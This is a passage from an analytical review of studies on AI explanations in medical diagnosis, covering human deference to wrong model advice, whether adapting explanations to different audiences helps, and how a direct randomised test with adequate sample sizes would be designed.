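Members of the public and physicians judged different images, so a difference between them could come from the people or from the task. Medical students did the same task as physicians but had less training, so comparing those two groups keeps the task constant. The share who counted as deferential was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points higher among people who knew less about skin disease than among those who knew more (p = 0.005).

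Columbia DBMI presents the student results as evidence that resistance to bad advice grows with clinical experience. The results do point that way, but they come from a single task. The measure also cannot separate deference from lack of knowledge, because students who know less will get fewer hard images right even without deferring to anyone.

The text helped physicians most clearly by bringing their confidence closer in line with their accuracy. Without the model, physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to how often they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With the language-model explanation, the correlation was 0.49. Judging from the statistics, that group had only about 26 physicians. The correlation shows only that more confident physicians were right more often, so all of them could still have been overconfident. For the public, the same kind of text weakened the link between confidence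 and accuracy when the model was wrong.

### Advice before or after a judgement

According to the preprint's summary, showing the advice first led to worse outcomes when the model was wrong. The detailed results are less definite, because people's final accuracy differed between the two orders by only 0.5 points for the public and 2 points for physicians, and neither difference was significant.

More people counted as deferential when the advice came first. The share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among the public, and 19 points higher among physicians who got the language-model explanation. Neither increase was significant after the researchers adjusted for age, experience and similar factors.

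Xu and colleagues sensibly recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. The experiment on choosing meal ingredients gives some support to designs that make people think first, but the dermatology results add little support.

### Would adapting the explanation have helped?

Xu and colleagues conclude that a "one-size-fits-all" approach is potentially hazardous. Their results allow a rough check. The benefit of adaptation is

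Δ = Σ w(g) · Q(g, best for g) − max over e of Σ w(g) · Q(g, e)

Here w(g) is the share of users who belong to group g, and Q(g, e) is the improvement in that group's decisions with explanation e. The first sum gives each group the explanation that suits it best. The second gives everyone the same explanation, chosen to do best overall. Suppose that half the users are members of the public and half are physicians:

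| Policy | Public | Physicians | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction for everyone | +4.8 | +25.8 | 15.3 |
| Language-model explanation for everyone | +7.7 | +17.7 | 12.7 |
| Explanation for the public, bare prediction for physicians | +7.7 | +25.8 | 16.8 |

Adapting to the audience would add about 1.5 points over the best single policy. All of that gain comes from the public, who did 2.9 points better with the explanation, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.102). The 1.5-point estimate is probably also too high, because choosing the better option for each group after seeing the results counts chance differences as gains.

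A designer worried mainly about the model's mistakes could instead give everyone the bare prediction, with no need to adapt it to the audience. The bare prediction harmed the public least when the model was wrong, and it improved physicians' leading diagnoses the most.

Xu and colleagues suggest similar photographs as one safer alternative for the public, because comparing images takes more active thought than reading a fluent argument. They may be right, but in their experiment the photographs lowered people's performance by 17.0 points when the model was wrong, a larger drop than with the prediction alone or the heatmap.

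The case for adapting explanations depends on whether the same explanation affects the two groups differently. The explanation did 2.9 points better than a bare prediction for the public and 8.1 points worse for physicians, a difference of 11 points. A rough calculation from the reported statistics gives a p-value of about 0.10 for this difference. The result is suggestive, but it could be due to chance or to the groups having different tasks.

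### Skill at the task or job title

If audiences differ, adapting explanations to them still requires knowing which differences matter. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared specialists in reading X-rays with other physicians. According to Nicolson and colleagues' summary, the specialists did not improve significantly, while the other physicians could benefit from explanations.

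All of Gaube and colleagues' participants were doctors, so a system that gave every doctor the same explanation would have missed the differences in skill among them. Skill at the task seems a more useful guide than profession for choosing an explanation. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, and the physicians who gained most from good explanations might also have lost most from bad ones, as the public did with skin photographs.

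The ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues examines users within a single profession. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of foetuses from 65 images at each of three stages. They were wrong by an average of 23.5 days when working alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant (p = 0.6).

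Participants varied widely around the average. After seeing the explanations, one participant went from agreeing with the model 49% of the time to 98%. Another dropped from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with it every time both before and after seeing the explanations. Some participants' estimates became less accurate.

Nicolson and colleagues then looked for factors that predicted who would benefit. Age, clinical experience, and earlier opinions and experience of AI did not. The only significant predictors were participants' opinions of the explanations after using them. Those who had found the explanations helpful had usually improved (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). Yu and colleagues similarly found that none of the factors they tested, including years of experience, clearly predicted which radiologists benefit from a model's predictions.

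With only ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study would probably have missed a moderate effect of experience. The explanations also always came last, so practice may account for some of the changes. Still, these results do not support a system that chooses explanations based on job title and years of service.

One alternative is to let people try an explanation and then decide whether to keep it. Participants' opinions after use were informative in this study, unlike the intensive-care doctors' ratings, which were unrelated to how explanations affected their prescriptions. The task may explain the difference. A hospital would be wise to check people's decisions as well as their opinions.

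### What the pooled evidence can show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Members of the public in the dermatology study fit this pattern. They reached 75.8% accuracy with a model that was right 83.3% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it.

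Vaccaro and colleagues found no reliable evidence that explanations changed the result. More recent experiments with specialists, including the dermatologists and radiologists described earlier, have found at most modest benefits.

An average effect close to zero may mean that explanations make little difference to anyone, in which case adapting them is a waste of effort, or that they help some people and harm others. If an explanation raises accuracy by 4 points for half of its users and lowers it by 4 points for the rest, the average effect is zero, but showing it only to the first half would raise overall accuracy by 2 points. Readers can't tell which is the case from a meta-analysis that combines students, lay people and doctors unless the original studies report results for each group and each explanation.

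### What a direct test would need

None of these studies compared adapted explanations with the best single explanation for everyone. The experiments with learned policies came closest, because they compared adaptive with fixed support, but the policy for choosing exercises had information about when the AI was wrong.

A direct test for moles could give the same photographs and the same question to patients, GPs and dermatologists. The researchers would assign people in each group at random to one of four conditions:

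| Condition | What each person sees |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The model's diagnosis alone |
| Best single explanation | The same explanation for everyone |
| Adapted | The version designed for that person's group |
| Swapped | A version designed for another group |

The benefit of adaptation is how much better people do with adapted explanations than with the best single one. Comparing adapted explanations with a bare prediction would mix this benefit with that of having any explanation. The swapped condition tests whether matching the explanation to its audience helps. If GPs do just as well with the patients' version as with their own, the adapted explanations may help simply because they are good explanations.

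The researchers should choose the best single explanation in an earlier experiment with different people. If they chose it using the results of the main experiment, luck would make it look better than it is. Every version should also describe the same prediction and evidence, so that no group does better just because it received better advice.

The test has to include the model's mistakes, with the explanations the system actually produces for them. In the dermatology study, each member of the public saw two images that the model got wrong, so a person's score on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Adding more mistakes to a short test would make that score more precise, but people might notice the higher error rate and become more suspicious than they would be in a clinic. Sixty photographs with ten mistakes would keep the error rate the same and give a much better measurement.

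The study would also need many participants. If people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the researchers would need about 390 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point benefit from adaptation at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 1,570 in each condition to detect the 1.5-point benefit in the calculation above. Longer tests would make each person's score more reliable and so reduce the number of people needed, which matters most for dermatologists because they are hard to recruit.

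Testing whether explanations should be adapted to individuals within a profession requires a different design. Each person would use every version of the explanation, in random order and on different photographs, then repeat this on another day. If the GPs who did best with similar photographs as explanations on the first day also did best with them on the second, a system could learn what suits each GP. If the ranking changed at random between days, the differences between individuals would be mostly noise.
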